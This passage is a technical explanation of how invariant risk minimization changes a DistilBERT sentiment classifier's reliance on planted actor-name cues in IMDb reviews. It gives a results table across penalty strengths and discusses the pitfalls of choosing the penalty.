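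The researchers in these experiments constructed sources that differed in the purity of the cue. Naturally occurring sources may be less useful. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage on a collection of real-world datasets, and little benefit on the inference task when the sources were different genres of text. It helped more when researchers constructed sources that differed in a known bias.

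The penalty can also discourage legitimate predictions when websites differ in their share of positive reviews. Suppose reviewers on two sites express their opinions in the same way, but 50% of the reviews on one site and 80% on the other are positive. A review whose wording gives no clue to its sentiment should then get a 50% probability of being positive on the first site and 80% on the second, so no single classifier is best for both, even one that uses only genuine sentiment words. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the share of each label the same.

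Their most direct test of sentiment used the actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues had planted in IMDb reviews. "Morgan Freeman" appeared mostly in positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly in negative ones. The names appeared in 5% of the training reviews, with a purity of 100% in one source and 85% in the other. The table shows how much adding a misleading name reduced accuracy, and the accuracy on the researchers' combined test set.

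| Training | Loss on negative reviews with "Morgan Freeman" | Loss on positive reviews with "Adam Sandler" | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 points | 15.1 points | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 17.9 points | 11.4 points | 74.5% |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 16.0 points | 8.0 points | 74.0% |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 13.4 points | 3.1 points | 73.2% |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 12.4 points | −0.1 points | 72.6% |
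| IRM, λ = 100 | 14.8 points | −5.1 points | 70.4% |

A weak penalty slightly improved combined accuracy but left most of the reliance on names. With λ = 75, Sandler's name no longer affected accuracy on positive reviews, but Freeman's still lowered accuracy on negative ones by 12.4 points. With λ = 100, Sandler's name raised accuracy on positive reviews, so the classifier had started to use it as a positive cue. Accuracy on reviews without an added name was also 4.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

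Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may already associate the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so one penalty does not suit both. The average of the two losses was lowest at λ = 100 because the negative value for Sandler partly cancelled the positive one for Freeman. A developer who chose λ by that average would pick the setting that reversed one of the cues.
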